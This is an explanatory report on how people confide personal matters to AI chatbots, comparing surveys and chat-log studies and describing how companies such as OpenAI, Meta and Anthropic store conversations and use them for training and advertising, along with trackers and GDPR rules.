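Proton found that fewer than one in five people trust AI companies with their sensitive data. DuckDuckGo found similar distrust in the United States, where 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data and 39% did not trust them at all. In the Elon survey, 31% had complete trust or a lot of trust that their conversations with AI were private, but YouGov had selected those respondents because they already used AI socially or for entertainment. In France, 56% of young people trusted AI at least partly to keep what they told it secret, though only 22% trusted it totally. Trust in privacy therefore looks rare or fairly common depending on whether partial trust is counted.

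People who confide in AI don't necessarily feel less informed about the risks. Ipsos BVA found that 32% of young French people said they knew what becomes of the information they give to AI, compared with 44% of those who used it for personal matters. Those who said they knew may be mistaken. DuckDuckGo asked its own respondents about specific practices, and 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default.

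Enock and Margetts asked about a different kind of trust, whether people believed the information a chatbot gave them. Each respondent rated two of six subjects, so each result comes from about 670 people. Chatbots were trusted at least somewhat by 71% on public services, 70% on climate change, 69% on legal matters, 67% on health and 63% on elections. On personal relationships, 38% trusted chatbots, while 90% trusted friends and family and 78% trusted experts. This fits Proton's finding that people still prefer to discuss their most intimate subjects with friends and family.

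It also makes the combination of low trust and frequent disclosure less puzzling. A woman who pastes her blood-test results into a chatbot may trust its explanation but distrust the company that stores her question. She has to trust the explanation for it to be useful, but she can be uneasy about the company and still decide to ask.

### Whether privacy companies get higher numbers

Proton and DuckDuckGo both sell or promote private chatbots, and DuckDuckGo ends its article on the survey by recommending its own. If such sponsors inflate their results, their numbers should be higher than those from universities and public bodies that asked about similar things.

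There is little sign of this in broad questions about personal topics. Proton's 60% of French AI users falls between the 55% and 66% that Ipsos BVA found among young French users, although young people probably confide more. In Britain, Proton's figure is 66%, while Oxford found that 55% of weekly users had ever sought emotional support. But Proton also counted finances and careers, which could easily account for the difference. A public body asking about the same topics might well have got a similar result.

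DuckDuckGo, a privacy company, reported a higher figure for secrets (32%) than the Elon and French surveys (about 19% each). However, both 19% figures are minimums, and DuckDuckGo may have counted things that people had kept from just one friend or colleague. It also did not weight its results. These differences could explain the whole gap, or DuckDuckGo's sponsorship could have contributed to it.

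Results for single topics point the other way. F-Secure (2026), a Finnish company that sells security software, found that at least 33.9% of users ask AI for personal advice on health, money and relationships. *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, from Exploding Topics, a website that tracks market trends, reports that 37% of AI users seek health advice and 42% use AI for financial planning. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, a university survey by Tran, Lu and colleagues, has the highest health figure. In it, 47% of American ChatGPT users named health and wellness, even though the researchers had asked only for topics that people discussed frequently. About 13% named legal guidance.

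There are too few surveys, and their questions differ too much, to detect a sponsor effect of five points, but one large enough to double Proton's result would be hard to miss. Whoever the sponsor, DuckDuckGo, Ipsos BVA, YouGov and the Oxford researchers all recruited from online panels, so their results would all be too high if panel members confide in chatbots more than other people do.

Sponsors have more obvious influence over how results are presented. DuckDuckGo led with the 56% figure for enthusiasts rather than the 32% for all AI users. Public bodies also choose which figures to emphasize. CNIL accurately reports that 80% of young people do not totally trust AI, but its survey also found that a majority trusted AI at least partly to keep their secrets. CNIL doesn't sell a chatbot, but as a privacy regulator it has a reason to stress distrust. A company can also leave a disappointing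 survey unpublished, which a comparison of published surveys would not reveal.

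## What chat records and experiments show about disclosure

All of these surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Records of real conversations avoid both problems, but the largest studies of them count messages or conversations, while Proton counted people. Their percentages are therefore much lower, and must be converted to shares of people before they can be compared with Proton's 66%.

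### What people talk to chatbots about

The largest study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, did not read the messages. Software removed names and other identifying details, and then one of OpenAI's models sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. To check the sorting, the researchers compared the model's labels with human labels on messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats shared with users' consent.

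Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Health shared a category with fitness, beauty and self-care. Based on the paper's other percentages, that category made up no more than about 10% of messages.

These figures leave out some of the chats most likely to contain secrets. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted chats and all users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. They also put each message in only one category, so a request to soften an email to an estranged brother would probably count as writing.

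Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published two studies of its users. One of them, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), analysed about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. It used Clio, a system in which Claude labels and summarises chats and staff see only results for groups of them. The study classed 2.9% of conversations as affective, meaning that the user had an emotional or psychological reason for the exchange, such as wanting relationship advice, counselling or company. Its *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that human raters agreed with Claude about the type of conversation 84% of the time. The study excluded requests for medical information, so the 2.9% isn't an estimate of how often people raise anything on Proton's list.

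Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to that list. The study started with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and cut them to about 639,000 to avoid counting heavy users repeatedly. In about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these requests (about 1.6% of the 639,000 conversations), careers 26% (about 1.5%), relationships 12% (about 0.7%) and personal finance 11% (about 0.6%).

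The two Anthropic percentages don't show that personal use doubled in a year, because the 2026 definition also covered practical questions, such as those about medication doses or credit card debt. Users asked for guidance about careers almost as often as about health, and more than twice as often as about relationships. This supports the suspicion that milder topics make up a good part of Proton's 66%.

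Outsiders cannot inspect the chats behind either company's results, so university researchers have asked people to donate their chat histories, which ChatGPT lets users download. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who used ChatGPT at least weekly. A model labelled 8.9% of the conversations as about health and another 3.5% as about mental health, or about one in eight in total. The labels cover factual questions as well as requests for guidance, which partly explains why the share is higher than Anthropic's. Sehgal and colleagues did not check the labels against human judgement, and people with a lot to hide may have refused to donate or deleted some chats first.

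### Personal details in the text

A chat's topic is only a rough guide to what the user reveals. Someone can ask how insulin works without having diabetes, or mention a diagnosis while asking for help translating a letter. Some researchers have therefore counted the personal details in chats.

Before 2025, researchers mostly had to rely on public collections such as WildChat. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English-language WildChat conversations, each from a different internet address. A commercial detector flagged names, organisations or other identifying details in over 70% of them, and in about half of the translation requests. GPT-4 classified almost 15% as touching on another sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

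The 70% figure is easy to misuse. Many of the names belonged to fictional characters, because people often used WildChat to write stories, and the detector sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. WildChat also offered free access to OpenAI's models through a third-party website, which may have attracted people who didn't want to make certain requests from their own accounts. The study is now mainly of historical interest as the first careful attempt to count what users disclose.

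Donated chat histories give a better picture of ordinary use. In February 2026, researchers at Rutgers University collected complete ChatGPT histories from more than a thousand people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) reports that a model flagged 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information.

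Most of this was fairly mild. Messages about money, family and relationships, physical health, mental health, and sex or dating made up about 5.8% of all messages. Adding jobs and education raises the share to 14.5%, so the figure depends on which topics count as sensitive, as much as it does in a survey.

The measured rate of health disclosure also depends on what is counted. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health information in 21.3% of 179,057 conversations from the same donors. The most common kind was the user's age, sex or occupation, given as background to a health or fitness question, followed by habits such as diet and exercise. Stigmatised subjects, including mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use, accounted for 8.1% of the conversations with health information, or 1.7% of all conversations.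 A journalist could accurately report that people discuss their health in about one chat in five, or a stigmatised health subject in about one in sixty.

### From messages to people

Small shares of messages can add up to large shares of people. Suppose that 2% of messages are sensitive, close to OpenAI's figure for relationships and personal reflection, and that each message is independent of the others. The chance that a user has sent at least one sensitive message after n messages is then:

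1 − 0.98^n

This passes 66% at 54 messages. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. At that rate, the average user would send 54 messages in about two weeks, so OpenAI's 1.9% is consistent with Proton's 66%.

If anything, the formula predicts too much disclosure. The median donor in Zaman and Hoque's data had sent 427 messages. If each message had a 2% chance of being sensitive, more than 99.9% of people who sent that many would have sent at least one sensitive message. Surveys find far lower rates, even allowing for forgetfulness and embarrassment. The likely reason is that the formula treats messages as independent, while sensitive ones come in bunches and some users send many more of them than others.

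A person who mentions a divorce will usually send several messages about it. The donors averaged about six messages per conversation. If every message in a sensitive conversation is sensitive, then when 2% of messages are sensitive, so are 2% of conversations, and it takes 54 conversations rather than 54 messages to reach 66%. Differences between users lower the figure further. The table compares these assumptions, and its last row uses an invented split in which a third of users have 80% of the sensitive conversations.

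| Assumption | Users with at least one sensitive message after 54 messages | After 427 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Every message is independent | 66% | Over 99.9% |
| Sensitive messages fill whole conversations of six | 17% | 76% |
| The same, with a third of users having 80% of these conversations | 15% | 56% |

There is good evidence that users differ this much. Sehgal and colleagues asked their participants about symptoms of depression. Among those with at least moderate symptoms, an average of 5.7% of conversations were about mental health, compared with 3.1% among the rest. The gaps between individuals were much wider. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If everyone had the same underlying rate and a typical history of 105 conversations, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points. In 2025 Jason Phang and colleagues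 at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found that a small number of ChatGPT users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

The timing of disclosures supports the same conclusion. Zaman and Garimella found that the median donor first sent something personal 14% of the way through their history, or at about the 60th message in a history of 427. If personal information appeared at random in 34.5% of everyone's messages, more than half of the donors would have disclosed something by their second message. On average, the first half of a donor's history contained 52% of their disclosures, so donors weren't simply holding back until they knew the chatbot better.

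Anthropic's 2025 study gives little evidence against clustering. No type of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, but the researchers sampled conversations at random from only two weeks, which would miss most of the times someone returned to the same problem. Anthropic notes that the low average shows heavy users did not drive the sample, but does not rule out that some exist.

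Chat records are therefore consistent with Proton's 66% but do not confirm it. Sehgal and colleagues could test it more directly by publishing how many of their 766 participants had at least one conversation about health, money, work or relationships. The share would probably be well above two-thirds, since one conversation in eight was about health and the median participant had held 105. But their participants were regular users, while Proton's survey may have included people who had tried a chatbot only a few times.

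### Confiding in a machine

Many people confide in chatbots, even though fewer than one in five told Proton that they trust AI companies with sensitive data. Part of the reason is that a chatbot reduces the fear of being judged for a secret, even if it adds to the separate worry about how the record might be used later.

In 1996 Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler reviewed 39 studies and found that people disclosed more on computer forms than by other means, especially when the alternative was a face-to-face interview and the questions were sensitive. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had people talk about their lives to an animated on-screen interviewer, telling some that software controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was software reported less fear of disclosing, tried less hard to make a good impression, and showed sadness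 more openly.

In a 2018 study, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner had 98 people chat by text with a human partner, but told some of them that the partner was a chatbot. Participants who talked about their feelings benefited about equally whether they thought the partner was a person or a chatbot. This suggests that a chatbot can meet some of the same needs as a human listener, but not that people disclose more to one.

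These experiments all predate today's chatbots and took place in universities, where participants had little reason to fear that anyone would sell their answers. They therefore measure how removing a human listener affects disclosure. An experiment on Auphan's concern would also have to vary whether a company keeps the conversation.

Interviews and surveys suggest that the absence of a human listener still matters to current users. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, some participants considered a chatbot more private than a person. One, who was still hiding their identity from friends, had asked a chatbot about sexual orientation after transitioning. For someone in that position, a friend who might tell others is a more immediate danger than a company that stores the conversation. Other participants held back because of data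 collection, and some worried that asking about a relationship would expose their partner without the partner's consent.

Convenience matters too. Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear*, a survey of 4,600 people about using AI for emotional support, describes chatbots as available at any hour, unlikely to judge and often free. It also found less use in France than in Britain and the United States, which fits the lower French figure in Proton's survey. Sehgal and colleagues' records show some demand for support at night. Participants with at least moderate depressive symptoms held 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the rest, although insomnia or shift work could explain some of the difference.

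### What users believe about privacy

People may also confide in chatbots because they misunderstand what happens to their chats. In *Hoovered up as a data point* (*Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. The researchers did not mention privacy when recruiting them, to avoid over-representing people with strong views on it.

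About half of the participants (54%) understood that opting out of training affects only future use of their chats. Another 36% thought it would also remove whatever a model had already learned from them. Almost half expected deleting their chats to do the same within days. Companies have no practical way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model without retraining it.

Zaman and Hoque found a similar gap between expectation and practice in ChatGPT's memory feature. OpenAI told users on its help page that they could teach ChatGPT something new by saying it. Of 7,051 updates to the donors' ChatGPT memories, only 4.6% followed a request to remember something, and the system saved the rest without being asked. A user who assumes that a confession stays in one conversation may therefore be wrong, even if no employee reads it.

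Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Malki and colleagues' survey also distinguished clearly between kinds of information. When asked what they would share if it was relevant to their task, 93% were not at all willing to give banking details and 51% refused to give a credit score. Only 21% refused outright to share their health and medical history, and 33% refused to share details of their personal life and relationships. So most were at least slightly willing to disclose the things on Proton's list, while protecting information that a thief could use straight away.

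They also worried more about some uses of their data than others. Nearly three-quarters were at most slightly concerned about companies training models on their chats. But 52% were concerned or very concerned when the researchers described a company selling insights from someone's health chats to advertisers, and only 39% had considered that possibility before. Auphan's warning is about this kind of use, but Proton asked about a guarantee against training, the use that worried these users least.

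### The privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is researchers' term for the mismatch between what people say about privacy and what they do. In an early demonstration in 2001, Sarah Spiekermann, Jens Grossklags and Bettina Berendt asked 171 people about their attitudes to privacy and then had them shop online with an animated sales assistant. The assistant, a distant forerunner of today's chatbots, asked personal questions, and many participants who had said they were concerned about privacy answered freely.

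One interpretation is that people care less about privacy than they claim. People can tell a pollster that privacy matters without giving anything up, so economists tend to put more weight on choices that involve a trade-off. In an experiment published in 2017, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked MIT students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students free pizza in return. The offer made students much more likely to give genuine addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy.

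Chatbot users can look equally unconcerned. Opting out of training is free, but only 7% of Malki and colleagues' participants had done it, and about three-quarters of those who knew about the option had not used it. Yet users can dislike profiling and still reasonably decide that an answer is worth the risk. Someone with chest pain at two in the morning gets a useful answer immediately, while the chance that the question will later affect them through advertising is uncertain and probably small.

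Critics reply that a choice shows what people want only if they know their options and can use them. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people who share data are judging the risks of one situation, so their behavior doesn't show how much they value privacy in general. In the 2026 study, Anthropic found that some people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. If the only alternative is no advice at all, using a chatbot is very weak evidence of how much someone values privacy.

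*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, similarly argues that its participants could protect only what the companies' settings allowed, however much they knew or worried. One participant used Claude almost exclusively for mental health because they believed its privacy protections were better than ChatGPT's. Whether or not that belief was right, the participant acted on a privacy concern once there seemed to be a way to do so.

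People's privacy choices also depend heavily on which option they start with. In an experiment published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that kept purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, then let them swap. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 for anonymity. If the starting option matters this much, then most users leaving a chatbot's default settings alone is weak evidence that they approve of them.

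The case that people care little is strongest for training, since few participants were worried about it and even informed users mostly ignored the opt-out. It is much weaker for profiling. About half of the same participants were troubled by it, and most had never considered it in the form the researchers described. Nearly all of them also refused to share banking details, which is hard to reconcile with general indifference. Most of the evidence therefore favours the critics, and a user's decision to type something intimate isn't good evidence that they accept its use for advertising.

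Apple came close to testing this in 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By most industry estimates, the majority of people refused. But refusing took one tap and had no downside they would notice, whereas someone who leaves a diagnosis out of a question to a chatbot will probably get a worse answer.

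## How chatbot conversations are used for training and advertising

Auphan's warning holds only if companies keep what people confide and use it for profiling. The largest chatbot companies all keep chats and may train on them unless the user objects, but only some use chats to choose advertisements. This section follows one message through storage, training and advertising, using the earlier example of a user who lost their job in March, owes £14,000 on two cards, has not told their partner, and asks which bill they can safely miss.

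The most detailed comparison of the companies' rules is *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* by Christakis (2026), a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes. It covers the policies, help pages and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026. It examines what the companies' rules allow, not what happens inside their systems, and leaves out Meta AI and business accounts. Christakis found a lack of transparency rather than abuse. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had examined the privacy policies of six American developers, including Meta, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats.

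### The path of one message

The user's browser encrypts the message before sending it to the company, which then decrypts it because an ordinary chatbot can't answer encrypted text. The company also receives information the user did not type. According to OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, this includes the user's IP address, general location, device and time of use.

The company then stores the message. OpenAI and Anthropic keep chats until the user deletes them. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, though users can change the period. Meta keeps chats for as long as it considers necessary. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also offer temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history and aren't used for training. OpenAI deletes these within 30 days and Google within about three days, unless they need them for safety or legal reasons.

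Software checks the message for signs of danger or abuse, and employees or contractors may read it. Christakis found that all five companies reserve the right to do this, even if the user opts out of training. A question about missed bills will rarely set off a safety check, but it might if the user added that they saw no way out. The long storage periods described earlier apply to chats that Anthropic flags, along with their safety scores, and to chats that Google's reviewers read to improve Gemini. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. In 2025, contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider that they had seen users' names, phone numbers and other personal details. Outsiders don't know how many chats reviewers read.

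If memory is on, ChatGPT may save personal details a user mentions, such as a job loss or debt, without being asked and use them in later conversations. OpenAI lists deleting a conversation and deleting a memory as separate actions, so someone who deletes a chat about debt should also check their saved memories.

The company may also add the message to the text it uses to train later models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that the model produces better answers. Models memorise some passages in the process, though they do not store every message as a database would. IAPP cites researchers at Stanford and Yale who got leading models to reproduce thousands of words of training text. Models are more likely to memorise text that appears many times, such as a famous book, so a stranger has little chance of seeing this user's question about bills.

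Users can opt out of training, but there are exceptions. Christakis found at least two companies that may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, even if that user has opted out. Google makes opting out inconvenient because one setting, Keep Activity, controls both whether it saves chats and whether it uses them to improve its services. A user who turns the setting off generally can't return to an old conversation.

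When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons. It may also keep chats that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account for training. The debt message could be kept in that form, and the user's partner would probably recognise the story even without a name.

The table gives the main consumer settings.

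| Company | Training on chats | How to opt out | Chats used to choose ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Yes, on the Free and Go plans |
| Google (Gemini) | On by default | Turn off Keep Activity | No ads in Gemini as of early 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | On by default | Turn off "Help improve Claude" | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | On by default | Objection form in the EU; no general setting in the US | Yes, but not in the EU, UK or South Korea at launch |

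### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless a user sent feedback or its safety systems flagged the conversation. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would start asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans for permission, and it gave existing users until 8 October to decide. Business customers were not affected. The notice had a large button for accepting the new terms and a smaller training switch, on by default. Anyone who clicked the button without looking at the switch agreed to training.

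Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training, though they can still delete a chat to keep it out of future training. Anthropic justified the longer period by saying that a new model takes 18 to 24 months to develop and that older chats help it detect misuse. The development time is a reason to keep chats for about two years, but less clearly for five. Christakis recommends that companies separate the two choices, so that people can help improve a model without accepting longer storage.

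The change shows that a company with a reputation for caution can loosen its privacy rules. But Claude still has no ads, and IAPP reports that Anthropic spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign to publicize this.

### Meta's use of AI conversations

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots. Meta uses conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp in this way only if the user has linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts.

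Users could adjust their general advertising preferences, but Meta gave them no setting to turn off this use, so the only sure way to avoid it was not to talk to Meta AI. Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch, so the change applied to only one of the four countries in Proton's survey, the United States.

Meta said it would not show advertisements based on conversations about religious or philosophical beliefs, political views, health, sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. The list does not include money or relationships, so Meta could use the message about the £14,000 debt, or a conversation about a failing marriage that did not touch on a listed subject.

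Advertisers pay Meta to find likely customers and receive totals such as views, clicks and sales, not the chats themselves. Meta's practice fits Auphan's warning better than any other, because Meta already profiles people for advertisers and is now adding chatbot conversations to the data it uses. It is harder to say how much the conversations improve its predictions, since Meta already knows what its users like, follow and watch, and often what they buy.

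### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the US on 9 February 2026. In an August update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it announced that they had launched in the UK and four other countries. It added 31 European countries, including France and Germany, from late August (*ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026). By the time Proton published its survey, ChatGPT had advertisements in all four countries surveyed.

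ChatGPT shows labelled advertisements below its answers to adults on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses them partly by the subject and purpose of the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it may also use past chats, memories and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. A user who turns personalisation off still sees advertisements based on the current chat.

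Personalised advertising is on by default in the United States, but in Europe OpenAI needs the user's consent. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that asks people to opt in before personalised advertising begins, and OpenAI's help page states that personalised advertisements are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. A French user may therefore see a mattress advertisement after asking about mattresses, while an American may see one because of something they said last week, which more clearly involves a lasting profile.

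Advertisers can describe the conversations in which they want their ads to appear. The advertisers' version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls these descriptions "context hints" and says they guide the matching but do not guarantee a place in any particular chat. PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads are getting conversion optimization* reports a standard price of $60 per thousand views and a recommended starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. If 1.5% of viewers clicked, paying $4 per click would cost the same as paying the standard price for views.

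By the end of August, OpenAI was selling advertisements at a rate of $1 billion a year and had more than a billion weekly users, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is at most a dollar a year per weekly user. ChatGPT's advertising business was less than seven months old and still small compared with that of Meta, whose 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, nearly all of it from advertising.

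### What ChatGPT's advertisers give and receive

OpenAI says that advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never a user's chats, memories, name or email address. But a click can still suggest what a user was asking about, as it can with search engine advertising. OpenAI lets advertisers put tracking codes in their links, so a lender could use one code in advertisements aimed at people planning holidays and another in advertisements aimed at people comparing loans. When someone clicks a loan advertisement and fills in an application, the lender learns their name and can guess what they had been asking ChatGPT about. The guess may be wrong, because context hints are not exact, and the lender still has not seen the conversation.

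Advertisers can also send OpenAI data about what visitors do on their websites, either by installing its Pixel, a piece of tracking code, or directly from their own servers. OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* allow the company to use this data to measure and improve its services and to build audiences for the advertiser. PPC Land reports that advertisers can also upload customers' email addresses and phone numbers to target those people or exclude them from a campaign, and can target Americans by ZIP code.

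OpenAI states in its European policy that it may learn about users' purchases from advertisers and use this information to show more relevant advertisements. This is relevant to the claim that chats add to existing profiling, because a chat may reveal why someone wanted a product, which a retailer usually doesn't know. Purchase data can then show whether the person bought it. OpenAI can now combine the two kinds of information for some users, but the policy does not specify how often it does so.

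### Whether money and relationships are protected

OpenAI's help page for users lists health, mental health and politics as examples of sensitive topics near which advertisements cannot appear. The 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* also excludes advertisements from conversations that reveal "relationship distress", "serious financial hardship", grief, loneliness or housing instability.

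The protection therefore depends on how bad the situation is. The British user with no job and a hidden debt should see no advertisement beside that chat. But an American who owes the same amount and only asks for the best rate on a $14,000 consolidation loan may well see one. OpenAI lets approved American lenders advertise personal loans and credit cards, although it bans advertisements for debt settlement and credit repair. Similarly, advertisements cannot appear beside a conversation about leaving a violent partner, but they probably can beside one about an anniversary present.

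Until April 2026, OpenAI had stricter rules and blocked advertisements by default in conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports a test by the marketing software company SE Ranking, which found advertisements on 28.69% of commercial health-care prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Commercial prompts seek a product or service, such as a fitness tracker or a dentist, so the figure does not show that OpenAI places advertisements beside people's accounts of their illnesses.

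The policy governs where advertisements appear, but not what information OpenAI uses to choose them. Suppose an American user describes serious hardship on Monday and sees no advertisement, then asks on Thursday for a cheap laptop. With personalisation on, OpenAI may draw on past chats and memories to choose Thursday's advertisement. OpenAI may well exclude chats like Monday's in practice, but it does not say so in its help page or advertising policy.

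### Trackers on chatbot websites

Other companies can learn about a chat without buying anything from the chatbot's owner. Many websites contain trackers, pieces of code from analytics and advertising firms that report which page a visitor has opened. By default, they often send the page's address and title. On a chatbot's website, the title is often a summary of the conversation, such as "Missing a credit card payment". *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found trackers collecting this kind of information on ChatGPT and Grok, and suggests that chatbot companies should use vaguer titles. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) adds that many chatbots encourage people to sign in, which makes it easier to connect a visit to a person.

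In the broadest test, which appeared in September 2026, researchers at IMDEA Networks in Madrid examined the websites of nine chatbots and the Android apps of eight. They found connections to 124 outside domains belonging to 44 companies, according to MacTechNews' *Studie*. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, reports that all nine chatbots used at least one advertising or tracking service. Six of the websites and three of the apps passed on data generated by the conversation, such as its title, web address or identification number. Four of the nine services let trackers keep collecting data after the user had rejected cookies, and paying for a subscription made no clear difference.

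Grok made links to conversations public by default and sent their addresses and titles to Meta and TikTok. When a user shared a Grok chat, those companies could also receive some of its text. The researchers placed test links in Grok conversations and recorded 70 visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries. ChatGPT sent conversation IDs to Datadog, a company that monitors software. Claude sent data about users' activity to eleven advertising platforms, but only if the user had accepted all cookies.

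Some of this data was sent with cookies or hashed email addresses. A hash is a fixed code that a program calculates from the address. An advertising platform that already has someone's address can calculate the same code and use it to identify them, even though the hash looks anonymous. Meta or TikTok could then add the title of a chat to that person's existing profile.

Kremer Legal's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026) says five of the nine websites give outsiders full access to chats through their links, provided the links are public. A link to a private chat opens only for its owner. The blogger ndurner raised this objection in *LeakyLM* to the researchers' first results, published in May, and argued that only Grok and some versions of Perplexity could have exposed what people wrote. The researchers also said they had no evidence that any tracking company had read a conversation.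 The test showed that titles and addresses reached advertising companies, but what those companies did with them is unknown.

AI assistants that run inside a web browser can collect more than the conversation. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, an audit of nine of them, found that they often sent the full content of a webpage to their own servers, sometimes including what the user had typed into forms. Some also shared users' prompts with trackers such as Google Analytics. Someone using such an assistant on their bank's website might reveal a debt without mentioning it in the chat.

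### What a model can infer from text

Profiling can use what people reveal about themselves without stating it. The pound sign in the debt message suggests that the user is British, and the worry about missing a bill suggests that they have little savings. Language models can draw such conclusions for little money and on a very large scale.

In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich had several models guess eight attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments, including age, income, location and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. In one example the model placed a user in Melbourne because they mentioned a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre common there. The researchers estimated that the models were about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than people.

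The researchers did not know the facts about the Reddit users, so they compared GPT-4's guesses with the conclusions of people who had read the comments carefully and could look things up online. GPT-4's guesses matched those conclusions 85% of the time, counting only attributes that a human could work out. GPT-4 would do worse on comments that contain no clues.

Models are less good at judging personality. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz of Columbia University had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate people's personalities from their Facebook posts, then compared the ratings with the people's own questionnaire answers. The average correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the ratings accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's questionnaire scores. With Moran Cerf, they then had people talk to a chatbot. The correlation was about 0.44 when they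 instructed the chatbot to draw out the user's personality, and about 0.22 in a more natural conversation.

A company that wanted to profile chatbot users would learn more from facts about them than from guesses about their character. It doesn't need a psychological theory to identify someone who is out of work and in debt. None of these experiments shows that a chatbot company infers traits for advertising. But OpenAI lets users see and delete the topics it uses to make their advertisements more relevant, so its system already makes at least a simple form of inference.

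### Special category data

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists all special category data: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. The UK kept this list after leaving the EU. A company may not use such data unless an exception applies, and the only realistic exception for advertising is the person's explicit consent.

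Debt and relationships as such are not on the list. Companies still need a legal basis to use other personal data, but they can sometimes rely on their own "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent. When users in Europe decline personalised advertisements, OpenAI cites legitimate interests for showing them advertisements based on the current chat, their location, the time of day and their device. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* describes such contextual advertisements as not using personal data. That is fair for an advertisement beside a news article, but a person's account of their own debts is personal data.

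Legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9, so OpenAI could not rely on them to choose an advertisement based on a chat about someone's illness. This may help explain why both OpenAI and Meta exclude health. Meta's excluded topics closely follow the list in Article 9, which is also why money is not one of them.

The EU's Court of Justice interprets special category data broadly, so the boundary is less clear than the list suggests. In 2022 the court ruled that the name of someone's partner can count as special category data if it reveals the person's sexual orientation. A man who asks a chatbot how to apologise to his husband has therefore probably disclosed special category data. In 2023, in a case brought by Meta, the court ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the strict rules cover the whole set. If the user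 with the £14,000 debt added that they had stopped taking their antidepressants, a company would struggle to argue that the message was only about money.

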